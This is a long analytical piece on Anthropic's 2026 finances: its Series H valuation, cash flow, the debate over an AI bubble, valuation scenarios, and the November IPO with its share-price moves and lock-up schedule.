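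Mowshowitz similarly writes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and kept $131 billion. The $10 billion difference is roughly what Anthropic has needed from investors over its whole life, after customers paid for the rest of its spending. His statement that Anthropic "has spent very little money" is misleading as a description of its costs, because compute alone cost $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

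Operations produced $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months, including about $2.7 billion in the third quarter despite that quarter's operating loss. The main reason is that donation matching and share awards count as expenses but use no cash. Excluding them turns the first half's $693 million operating loss into a $1.6 billion profit. The other $2.3 billion of the first half's $3.9 billion in operating cash probably came from interest, customers who paid in advance and bills that were not yet due.

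Anthropic can produce cash in 2026 without contradicting a forecast, still in circulation when the round closed, that it would not break even until 2028, because Smalera's version of the forecast concerns full-year profit rather than cash flow. He dates it to the summer of 2025, when quarterly revenue was about a twelfth of its present level. After three quarters, Anthropic's operating loss for the year was $1.26 billion, so it needs a fourth-quarter operating profit larger than that to make an operating profit in 2026. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that accounting charges of $94 billion on its financing agreements took the nine-month net loss to $104 billion, which puts a net profit for the year out of reach.

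Operating cash flow also leaves out money a company spends on buildings and equipment. Anthropic has mostly avoided this spending by renting, but it could face larger upfront costs as it develops its own infrastructure. It told investors in the S-1 to expect higher costs and continued losses.

### Is a safety company financing faster AI?

Critics see a contradiction in Anthropic raising billions of dollars to build advanced AI while describing it as a possible danger to humanity. They argue that more compute lets Anthropic train more capable models sooner, which leads competitors to spend more and leaves everyone less time to work out how to control the models. On this view, spending some of the money on safety research does not make up for the risk added by the rest of the spending.

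Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and how much it would be willing to give up for safety. He also thinks Anthropic is unwilling to slow down unless the whole industry does.

In November, Anthropic added another warning, saying it might "imminently" reach its Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress, according to Rijo. The policy sets out the safeguards Anthropic must have as its models become more capable, and reaching the threshold could bring extra safety requirements. That is awkward for a company buying as much compute as it can, but it also shows that Anthropic was willing to tell investors about the threshold.

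Anthropic has long argued that safety research needs the most capable models available. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable models, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The company also argues that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic takes part, and that a safety-minded company among the leading developers can influence its competitors and governments. Staying among the leading developers is expensive, so Anthropic needs customers and investors.

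The first part of this argument is fairly strong, since nobody can test a dangerous ability in a model that lacks it. But it supports access to frontier models, which a developer could have without trying to serve as many customers as possible. The need for revenue better explains a $900 billion compute bill. The claim about influence is harder to assess because it depends on what OpenAI, Google and others would have done if Anthropic had stayed small.

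The accounts confirm the critics' point about the scale of the spending. They do not show how much of the compute goes to making models more capable and how much to answering customers' requests. The split matters because serving more people with an existing model does less to speed up AI development than training a new one. The accounts also give no figure for safety research, so they cannot show whether money raised in the name of safety has led to more of that research.

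Anthropic could settle part of the dispute by publishing the share of its compute that goes to safety research and how that share changes as the total grows. It could also report what its precautions cost. It already does something similar by estimating how much revenue came from customers who broke its rules. A comparable figure for models it delayed or restricted, such as Mythos, would show investors how much money it gives up for safety.

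Employees may put more pressure on Anthropic over this than its shareholders can. According to Nolan, the company warned in its S-1 that many employees joined because of its safety mission, and that some could leave if they came to believe it was failing that mission.

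## The argument over whether the valuation was part of a bubble

Series H investors paid mostly for profits that Anthropic had yet to earn. A bubble exists when prices are higher than expected profits can support, so even a fast-growing company can be in one if buyers paid for still faster growth. A later fall in price does not prove there was a bubble, because the company's prospects may have worsened after investors bought.

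Between May and November, some critics said that Anthropic was worth far less than $965 billion. Others said that the industry was building too many data centres, buying too many chips and taking on too much debt, which could be true even if Anthropic's valuation was right.

### Warnings about the whole build-out

Gary Gensler, a former chair of the SEC, told CNN in November that AI was "already a bubble". He compared it with electricity in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s, when investors paid for infrastructure years before the revenue arrived (Wilkins, 2026, *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is “Already a Bubble”*). Gensler expects a downturn to begin before the 2028 election. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, said the same week that the world economy was "standing on one leg, on the AI leg". She was describing how much damage a fall would do,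 without estimating how likely one is.

Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for AI computing by October, against $130 billion in all of 2023, according to the US Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report of 13 November (樊, 2026, *美联储重磅报告*). Such debt made up about 31% of new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies, up from less than 6%. 财联社's *美联储重磅报告* (2026) adds that technology companies had taken on about $3 trillion of future leases and guarantees, so their losses in a downturn could be larger than their balance sheets suggest. The Fed also found that share prices were still high but had fallen relative to forecast profits over the past year. Profit forecasts had therefore risen faster than prices, which doesn't usually happen in a bubble unless the forecasts are too optimistic.

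A glut of data centres would hurt their owners and lenders first. It could help an AI developer that rents capacity at market prices, because rents would fall. Anthropic would benefit less than most, since it has signed long contracts at 2026 prices.

### What $965 billion requires

Suppose a Series H investor wants a 10% yearly return for ten years and Anthropic pays no dividends. The company then has to reach a certain size by May 2036:

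1. Value: $965 billion × 1.10¹⁰ = about $2.5 trillion
2. Yearly profit, if the shares then trade at 25 times earnings: $2.5 trillion ÷ 25 = $100 billion
3. Yearly revenue, at a 25% profit margin: $100 billion ÷ 0.25 = $400 billion
4. Growth from $47 billion: about 24% a year

A profit of $100 billion would fall between Meta's and Apple's today. The revenue Anthropic would need depends heavily on its profit margin and the number of shares. In one case in the table, the share count grows by 3% a year, so the company would have to be worth $3.4 trillion for each share to earn the same return.

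| Profit margin | Growth in share count | Revenue needed in 2036 | Yearly growth from $47 billion in May | Yearly growth from $81 billion in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | $400 billion | 24% | 18% |
| 25% | 3% a year | $540 billion | 28% | 22% |
| 15% | None | $670 billion | 30% | 25% |
| 15% | 3% a year | $900 billion | 34% | 29% |

Some dilution is certain. The share count implied by the IPO was about 10% higher than the one implied by the Series H, after adjusting for the apparent split. The table overstates the harm from new shares sold for cash, because the company keeps the cash, but shares given to employees bring in none.

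The first row uses assumptions favorable to Anthropic. The economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings put the median operating margin of large US technology companies at 23.9% and their share prices at 21.3 times expected earnings. With those figures and a 21% tax rate, Anthropic would need about $620 billion of revenue, or growth of just under 30% a year.

Anthropic's revenue has grown far faster than on any of these paths. On the 24% path, it would have reached October's pace of $81 billion a year only near the end of 2028. But Anthropic's profit margin is far below the target. To keep 25% of revenue after tax, it would need to earn about 32% before tax. It earned 8% in its best quarter, and 15% in the third quarter on its own adjusted measure.

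### Why analysts got such different answers

Several analysts have made similar calculations, mostly for the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic was reportedly seeking in its IPO. The last column scales their results down in proportion to the May valuation, but this gives only a rough guide.

| Analysis | Valuation tested | Revenue needed | Revenue scaled to $965 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolfes | $965 billion | $345–450 billion in 2030 | $345–450 billion |
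| Bernstein and Cummings | $2 trillion | $519 billion in 2031 | $250 billion |
| Chan Ahn, 10% return | $2 trillion | $725 billion in 2036 | $350 billion |
| Chan Ahn, 13% return | $2 trillion | $950 billion in 2036 | $460 billion |

Rolfes' figure is close to the $400 billion calculated above, but Anthropic would have to reach it about six years sooner. He assumes that investors require a return of 12% a year, which takes the $965 billion valuation to about $1.5 trillion in 2030. He also assumes that cash flow grows by only 3% a year after that, so investors would pay about 11 times cash flow. Anthropic would then need roughly $133 billion of free cash flow in 2030, which would require growth of 62% to 73% a year.

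A company that had just grown by more than 60% would be unlikely to slow to 3% the next year. If investors in 2030 paid 25 times cash flow instead of 11, the required revenue would drop to between $175 billion and $200 billion. ION Analytics, a financial news and data company, cites a reported Anthropic projection of $200 billion for 2028. Rolfes' own central forecast for 2030 was $250 billion to $350 billion, from which he valued Anthropic at $550 billion to $875 billion. He therefore thought the May price was somewhat too high, though he thought well of the business.

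Bernstein and Cummings (2026) read the S-1 and concluded in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* that the company still looked "bubbly". But they also calculated that $251 billion of revenue in 2031 would support about half of the $2 trillion valuation, which is slightly more than the May valuation. Revenue would reach that level if it grew 40% a year from $47 billion. The inputs they list seem to require more revenue to support the May valuation, about $310 billion, but even that would take growth of only 46% a year.

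Ahn's method, as reported by the brokerage Webull, uses the same 25% margin and 25-times multiple as the calculation above. In his calculation, raising the required return from 10% to 13% adds about 30% to the revenue Anthropic needs.

The research firm New Constructs was much harsher, calling the planned IPO "an unprecedented test of investor gullibility" and valuing Anthropic at as little as $144 billion (Dina, 2026, *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*). Even in that lowest scenario, Anthropic makes $89 billion of after-tax operating profit in 2035, about as much as Meta makes now. At 25 times earnings, a company with that profit would be worth $2.2 trillion in 2035. Discounted at 10% a year, that is about $940 billion today, close to the Series H valuation. To get $144 billion from the same profit, New Constructs must deduct very heavy investment before 2035, give later profits little value,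 or both. Its middle case, with revenue growing 36% a year from 2028, values Anthropic at $1.1 trillion, more than the May valuation.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University known for his company valuations, valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion in October. 智通财经's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) reports that he expects about $1 trillion of revenue in 2036, with a range from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion. The finance professor Ludovic Phalippou doubts that such valuations are worth much. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), he argues that nobody can forecast the AI industry even five years ahead, and that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics. The top of Damodaran's range is more than seven times the bottom, which supports Phalippou's argument. The calculations can still serve a more modest purpose than finding the right price, which is to show what a buyer has to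 believe.

### How large the market could be

How plausible $400 billion of revenue is depends on whether Anthropic is replacing software or professional work. That revenue would be 40% of the $1 trillion global software market. A week before the round closed, Trefis' *Anthropic At $1 Trillion May Actually Be Cheap* (2026) argued that software was the wrong comparison, because companies use Claude for work they would otherwise pay professionals to do. It cited a McKinsey estimate that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion of value a year. The $400 billion would be 9% to 15% of that.

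Anthropic has reportedly made a more ambitious version of the argument. Fortune (2026) wrote in August, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company was telling investors its market was worth $30 trillion, a figure that counts all the work AI models could do. $400 billion is 1.3% of that.

The labour comparison is a fair measure of how useful the product might be, but a poor guide to revenue. If Claude does legal work worth $100 and three competitors can do it too, the price will move towards the cost of running the models, and the law firm or its clients will keep most of the $100. The size of the market therefore helps Anthropic's investors only if the company can charge well above its costs.

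### Cheap models and falling prices

Competition is the best argument that the May price was too high, because it affects whether Anthropic can earn the profit margin that price requires. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, let customers buy similar work from many suppliers. New Constructs argues that they leave companies selling closed models without pricing power. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that customers have set tighter spending limits or begun sending some of their work to cheaper Chinese models. One company had reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in one month.

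Cordle, in *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap*, described the problem in June as a trap. High token prices protect Anthropic's revenue multiple but drive customers away, while low prices keep the customers and undermine the multiple. A rough example shows how expensive a price cut can be. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $58 on compute for every $100 of revenue:

| For the same amount of work | Before | After a 20% price cut | After a 20% cut in both price and compute cost |
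|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 | $80 |
| Compute | $58 | $58 | $46 |
| Left for everything else | $42 | $22 | $34 |
| Extra usage needed to make up the loss | – | 91% | 25% |

The example overstates the effect, since the compute used for training does not rise with usage. Still, a company can afford to cut prices only if its computing costs fall too.

*The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) notes that Anthropic's compute costs fell from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48% over most of the past two years, then rose again in the third quarter. Rolfes had called that quarter the real test, because Anthropic's discount on SpaceX capacity ended in July. By his method, gross margin fell from 52% to 42%, worse than the trend he hoped for but still within the 40% to 50% range he thought the May valuation required.

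List prices are also under pressure. Anthropic cancelled a September increase in the price of its mid-range Sonnet 5 model from $2 to $3 per million tokens read and from $10 to $15 per million written. But real prices have fallen less than list prices have. According to AllMind, models since Claude 4.7 split the same text into about 30% more tokens, so a customer pays about 30% more for that text if the price per token is unchanged.

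Rolfes responds to the open-weight argument by saying that benchmark leads last only six to twelve months, while switching remains difficult for longer. Claude Code is part of many customers' software testing and compliance systems, so replacing it takes more than choosing another model. Damodaran thinks nobody has fully tested this. He lists cheaper open models, OpenAI's gains and Anthropic's shortage of compute among the causes of the third-quarter slowdown. If the shortage held back sales, some of the slowdown was not due to weaker demand.

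The 2026 revenue figures favour Anthropic, since price cuts explain little of the third-quarter slowdown and growth picked up again in October. The profit figures are less favourable, since Anthropic has not yet shown that it can sell at these prices and keep a pre-tax margin anywhere near 32%.

### A few large customers and suppliers

Anthropic gets a quarter of its revenue from five customers. If all five had left at the end of October, its run rate would have fallen from $81 billion to about $61 billion, still well above the $47 billion run rate when investors bought in May. Damodaran also notes that over 1,900 customers now spend at least $1 million a year, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier. Customer concentration alone is therefore a weak argument against the May price, though large customers may all cut spending together in a recession.

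The objection that Anthropic depends on its suppliers is harder to dismiss. Rolfes estimated that an emergency move out of SpaceX's data centres would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, which Anthropic could easily pay. It would have more trouble replacing Amazon, Google or Broadcom, which provide capacity, financing or both. An interviewee in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* questioned how many more deals Anthropic could do in which cloud companies finance their own customer. The replies to the circular financing objection apply here too, and the strongest is that Anthropic's operations generate cash.

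### Commitments that outlast demand

Anthropic's fixed commitments make a disappointing year dangerous. Bernstein and Cummings report that $516 billion of the $795 billion in compute commitments disclosed in the S-1 was broadly non-cancellable, more than six years of revenue at October's pace. Anthropic could in principle escape the other $279 billion if demand failed. It might also sublet capacity it did not need, but a slump in demand for AI would leave its competitors trying to do the same.

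The economist Dean Baker argues in *It's the Silly Season on Wall Street* (2026) that investors who value Anthropic on a multiple of revenue ignore these costs. He describes a hypothetical company with $300 billion of revenue and $300 billion of costs, which would be worth $1.5 trillion at five times revenue despite making no profit. He is right about the method but wrong that Anthropic owes several hundred billion dollars a year for computing. Its disclosed commitments average about $117 billion a year even in the heaviest period.

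Damodaran also points to a credit rating of BB+, one step below investment grade, and to the possibility that businesses will cut spending on AI agents in a downturn. Anthropic's large cash balance gives it several years to adjust. The commitments make the bad outcomes worse, though they do not show that $965 billion was too much. If sales stalled, Anthropic would still have to pay for the capacity it had ordered, while a software company could cut costs and survive as a smaller business.

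### How far the dot-com comparison holds

The table compares valuations with the last full calendar year's revenue. The first three rows use figures from R&D World, and the SpaceX figures come from AllMind.

| Company | Valuation | Last full year's revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon IPO, May 1997 | $438 million | $15.7 million | 28 |
| Facebook IPO, May 2012 | $104 billion | $3.7 billion | 28 |
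| Uber IPO, May 2019 | $82.4 billion | $11.3 billion | 7 |
| SpaceX IPO, June 2026 | $1,765 billion | $18.7 billion | 95 |
| Anthropic Series H, May 2026 | $965 billion | $4.6 billion | 210 |

Anthropic looks extremely expensive on this measure, but its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 exceeded its revenue for all of 2025. The valuation was 20.5 times its run-rate revenue, a lower multiple than Amazon's. That comparison favors Anthropic, however, because Amazon was also growing and its multiple uses older revenue. Amazon's later success does little to settle the question, since many other internet companies of the period failed.

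Baker likens Anthropic to a man in an old joke who buys apples for ten cents, sells them for five and hopes to make up the loss by selling more. The comparison fitted many dot-com companies better than it fits Anthropic, which made an operating profit in the second quarter.

The build-out is easier to compare with the telecoms boom of the 1990s. The Fed thinks the pace of investment may soon exceed that of the boom. Cloud companies have paid for much of the build-out from their own profits, which the phone companies of the 1990s often lacked, but they are borrowing more, which weakens that protection.

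Investors have answered by comparing Anthropic with other AI stocks. Six Anthropic backers told the Financial Times in August that they expected a $2 trillion listing, and Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, argued that this would price the company below its peers. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz had made a similar case in the spring in *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months*, which valued the company at 17 times its expected revenue for the next twelve months, against 49 times for Palantir, a data company that was growing much more slowly. He thought Anthropic's need for capital and uncertain profits explained part of the discount. The comparison is a good answer to someone who thinks Anthropic alone is overpriced, but it does not answer Gensler, because Palantir's price is a poor benchmark if AI stocks as a group are overpriced.

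### Why a high listing price does not settle it

Anthropic's IPO price gave Series H investors a 41% gain on paper, which shows that other people were willing to pay more six months later. Dot-com companies also listed at high prices, so both sides would have predicted a successful IPO.

The first public prices are also a poor measure of what all shareholders think, because lock-up agreements stop most existing holders from selling immediately. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expected sales after the lock-ups to limit any gains. The middle half of its estimates for Anthropic's market value 90 days after the listing ran from $975 billion to $1.4 trillion, and it gave a one-in-ten chance of a value below $800 billion. According to *The Economy Is Low Key Crashing Right Now* (Tangermann, 2026), the shares had fallen from above $111 to just over the $83 offer price by the second day of trading.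 That is a drop of about a quarter, and expected profits for the 2030s are very unlikely to have changed that much in the same time.

OpenAI's struggle to fill its autumn round is slightly better evidence against a general mania, since investors willing to pay any price for AI would not have objected to OpenAI's. A more useful test will come from late 2027, when Anthropic's compute payments rise sharply. If its revenue keeps growing by 20% or more a year and its pre-tax margin climbs towards 30%, the investors who bought in May will have paid a reasonable price. If competition holds that margin near 15%, Anthropic will need well over $800 billion in annual revenue by 2036 for them to earn their 10% return.

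## From the private round to the stock market, June to December 2026

Four days after the Series H closed, Anthropic began the process of going public, and it listed less than six months later. By 3 December, investors who had paid the full $589.01 a share in May had roughly doubled their money on paper, although lock-up agreements still kept most of them from selling.

### What a confidential filing allows

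Anthropic confidentially sent its draft S-1 to the SEC on 1 June. Filing confidentially lets a company answer the regulator's questions and correct its documents before customers, competitors and journalists see them. The company can also abandon the plan without publishing its accounts. Anthropic said the filing gave it "the option to go public" and that any listing would depend on market conditions.

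The SEC requires a company to publish its filing at least 15 days before the roadshow, the series of meetings at which it pitches the shares to investors. Anthropic (2026) filed its public S-1 on 26 October, almost as late as this rule allowed, without a price or a number of shares. It set a price range exactly 15 days later. The public had 24 days to read the accounts before trading began.

SpaceX was closer to going public than Anthropic. It had filed confidentially in April, published its accounts on 20 May and aimed to list on 12 June, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. AllMind reports that SpaceX raised $75 billion, or $86.25 billion if its underwriters sold all the extra shares available to them, at a valuation of $1.765 trillion. OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had recently filed a confidential S-1. It had not chosen a date and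 warned that "it may be a while".

### Why being first might matter

All three companies needed money for computing, and large investors usually limit how much they put into one industry. Suppose a pension fund will hold at most $5 billion of shares in AI developers. If it buys $4 billion of Anthropic in November, it has $1 billion left for OpenAI. The first company to list also gets its cash sooner and can offer staff shares they will be able to sell.

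Going second has advantages too. OpenAI could read Anthropic's accounts, see what investors objected to and watch the share price before choosing its own.

The year's events only partly support the first argument. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June listing, and Anthropic raised more five months later, so one huge listing did not use up investors' demand. OpenAI struggled to fill its private round that autumn, which fits the argument better, but its losses were large enough to put investors off anyway.

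### How the offering grew

Anthropic first proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). That would have raised $57.8 billion to $64.4 billion. The underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, then asked investors how many they wanted and at what price.

Anthropic's amendment of 17 November left the terms unchanged. A day later the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, $5 above the top of the range (Anthropic, 2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, about $20 billion more than 825 million shares would have raised at the middle of the range. The extra shares account for about $11.5 billion of the difference and the higher price for about $8.8 billion. In May, Anthropic had also raised more money than planned, but it had kept the price unchanged.

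In August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was working on a plan to let existing shareholders sell in the offering and was considering longer lock-ups than usual. Existing shareholders ultimately sold 23.6 million shares for about $2 billion, or 2.4% of the offering.

The underwriters also had an option to buy another 147 million shares. Banks usually sell such shares at the start, before they own them. If the price rises, they buy the shares from the company at the offer price, less their fee. If it falls, they can buy them more cheaply in the market, which supports the price. Anthropic's underwriters had bought all 147 million from the company by 20 November, so they no longer had that reason to buy in the market when the shares fell below $83 the following week.

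| Part of the sale | Shares | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Offering as priced | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Underwriters' option | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
| Private placement with seven companies | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| Total | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

The public offering was the largest on record, ahead of SpaceX's whether or not the option is counted. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and the existing shareholders' part of the proceeds. That is 1.8 times the Series H.

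Zinner also reports that Google's agreement had $20 billion of conditional money left before the private placement and $10 billion after it. Google had therefore probably paid $10 billion of the original $30 billion before November, which fits the inference that it supplied the unexplained $10 billion in the Series H. Amazon and Google together now have at most $25 billion of conditional money left.

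### The ten-for-one split

Anthropic split its Class A and Class N shares ten for one on 17 September, as 东方财富网's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026) reports from the S-1. This confirms the ratio that Amazon's conversion prices had suggested. The $589.01 a share that Series H investors paid is equivalent to $58.90 after the split.

*How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) describes investors who had made about 15 times their money, including one that bought in the Series E of March 2025. The full price in that round was $56.09 a share, or $5.61 after the split, and $83 is 14.8 times that, which is consistent with the reported return.

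### What Series H investors gained

The table compares the share price at several points with the $83 offer price and with the $58.90 that Series H investors paid.

| 2026 | Price | Against the offer price | Against the Series H price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | – | +41% |
| 19 November, open | $111.50 | +34% | +89% |
| 19 November, close | About $97 | +17% | +65% |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | +7% | +51% |
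| Lowest price, week of 23 November | $73.85 | −11% | +25% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% | +81% |
| 3 December | About $120 | +44% | +103% |

A lead investor that put in $2 billion in May had shares worth about $4.1 billion by 3 December. All the shares sold at the full Series H price cost $59.5 billion and were worth about $121 billion by then, though some belong to Amazon and other business partners.

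Even at the stock's lowest price, Series H investors had a gain, while anyone who had bought at the first public price of $111.50 had lost about a third of their money.

Earlier backers, who had invested when Anthropic was smaller and more likely to fail, did much better than either group. At least four venture firms stood to make ten times their money or more, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) names two of the largest venture shareholders.

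### Why the price moved so much

The shares reached $115.10 on their first day of trading, according to Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*, then lost more than half of their opening gain by the close. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that US share indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day because investors worried about the outlook for AI.

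If Anthropic had sold its 1.127 billion shares at the first day's closing price instead of $83, buyers would have paid about $16 billion more. But the shares were trading below $83 within days, so the common criticism that bankers set the price too low is weak here.

The market as a whole does not explain that fall, since Anthropic's shares slid on 23 November while other AI stocks surged on Jensen Huang's return to the chipmaker Nvidia. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, looked for the cause in the company's governance and the number of shares soon to come onto the market.

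The shares recovered just as abruptly. They gained 10.98% on 27 November, when the Nasdaq Composite index rose 2.31%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). They rose another 15.9% on 30 November and closed above $100 for the first time, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

Anthropic's shares rose 8.3% to a record close on 3 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) puts the price at $119.68, but it appeared three hours before US trading ended, so the close may have been slightly different.

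The reason for the rebound is unclear. One possible cause is Anthropic's coming entry into the Nasdaq-100 index, and according to *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) this could push the shares higher still. Funds that track the index have to buy a stock when it joins, at whatever price, and other investors may buy first to sell to them.

### Why the company's value rose more than its shares

Anthropic's valuation rose 55% between the Series H and the IPO, but a Series H investor's shares gained only 41% because the number of shares had increased.

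| | Series H | IPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per share, after the split | $58.90 | $83 | +41% |
| Number of shares | 16.4 billion | About 18.1 billion | +10% |
| Value of the company | $965 billion | About $1.5 trillion | +55% |

The first two changes multiply to give the third (1.41 × 1.10 = 1.55). If the IPO count includes the shares Anthropic sold in November, they account for about 1.3 billion of the extra 1.7 billion shares, before the underwriters' option. Buyers paid about $105 billion for them, which raised the value of the company but not of anyone's existing shares. Most of the other 400 million were probably shares for employees, but that number is very rough because the $1.5 trillion is rounded.

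Some published market values are much lower than the fully diluted $1.5 trillion because they count only shares already issued. There were about 13.4 billion of these after the offering, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At $83 each, they were worth $1.11 trillion, only 15% more than the May valuation of $965 billion. That comparison understates the rise, since the May valuation, like the $1.5 trillion figure, seems to have included shares promised but not yet issued.

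At about $120 a share, the fully diluted value is roughly $2.2 trillion, more than the $2 trillion Anthropic reportedly hoped for in the IPO. The shares already issued are worth about $1.6 trillion. Both figures are above the middle half of FutureSearch's estimates, though those were for mid-February, after several lock-ups have ended.

### When earlier investors can sell

MarketWatch's columnist Michael Kramer took these dates from the prospectus:

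| Date | Shares that holders become free to sell |
|---|---|
| First day of trading | Up to 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

More shares become available for sale roughly every two weeks after each set of results, until holders can sell them all. The first shares released belonged to current and former employees, consultants, officers and directors other than the founders. Most Series H investors therefore appear unable to sell before 15 December, and under the prospectus they may have to wait for several of the later release dates to sell all their shares.

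Kramer warned on 20 November that this supply could push the price down. The offering put only about 8.4% of the company on the market, and the releases up to 2 February add more shares than the IPO did. The price has risen by about a third since he wrote, but his argument has not really been tested because no shares have come out of lock-up since the first day.

The December release of 303 million shares, worth about $36 billion at the latest price, is large but not overwhelming, since investors traded 857 million shares on the first day alone. Investors have known the dates since November, so the price may already reflect them. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, still lists lock-up expiries and insider sales as the main threats to a price above $100.

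Anthropic's finance chief, Rao (2026), reported in *SEC Form 4* that he used options to buy 830,000 shares at $1.30 on 27 November and sold them the same day at about $90 to $92, for roughly $75 million. The sale covered only about 5% of the shares and options listed in the filing. Executives often sell for tax reasons or to diversify, so the sale is weak evidence of his view of the price.

### OpenAI's listing plans

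When Anthropic filed its draft in June, rumours had OpenAI listing as early as September. The company's own statements then pointed to later dates:

- In June, Sam Altman told staff to expect a listing "within the next year", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026).
- In August, finance chief Sarah Friar told them it would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, as Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, reports.
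- In September, OpenAI ruled out 2026. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) links the decision to concern about the pace of AI development.
- In November, president Greg Brockman expected the company to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

By 1 December, OpenAI's IPO was expected in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). This was a delay only compared with the summer's rumours. It narrowed the timeframe Brockman had given a month earlier, and a listing by early June would still meet Altman's original deadline.

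Safety may have been one reason OpenAI waited. It also had commercial reasons, since its losses were widening and Anthropic had passed it on revenue. Waiting gave OpenAI time to improve its finances before it has to publish its accounts.

### What analysts made of the demand

Before the offering, the investor Jack Selby warned that a weak result could hurt confidence in AI shares generally. Anthropic instead sold more shares than planned, at a higher price, in a falling market. Part of the demand came from private individuals, for whom Anthropic had set aside up to 20% of the shares, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*.

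Analysts were cautious despite the sale. Bob O'Donnell of TECHnalysis Research told The Guardian that the launch was a critical step in reassuring the market, "but it's really just the beginning". A strategist quoted by Dina noted that the largest IPO in history had come "late in the A.I. cycle". Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to Dario Amodei in October that the listing could bring volatility and risk into the financial system. The shares did prove volatile, but swings in one company's shares don't necessarily endanger banks or other lenders.

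Altman was the most optimistic, telling Semafor in the week of the listing that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. OpenAI's difficulty in filling its own round casts some doubt on that claim, because investors put $93.5 billion into Anthropic's public offering during the same weeks.
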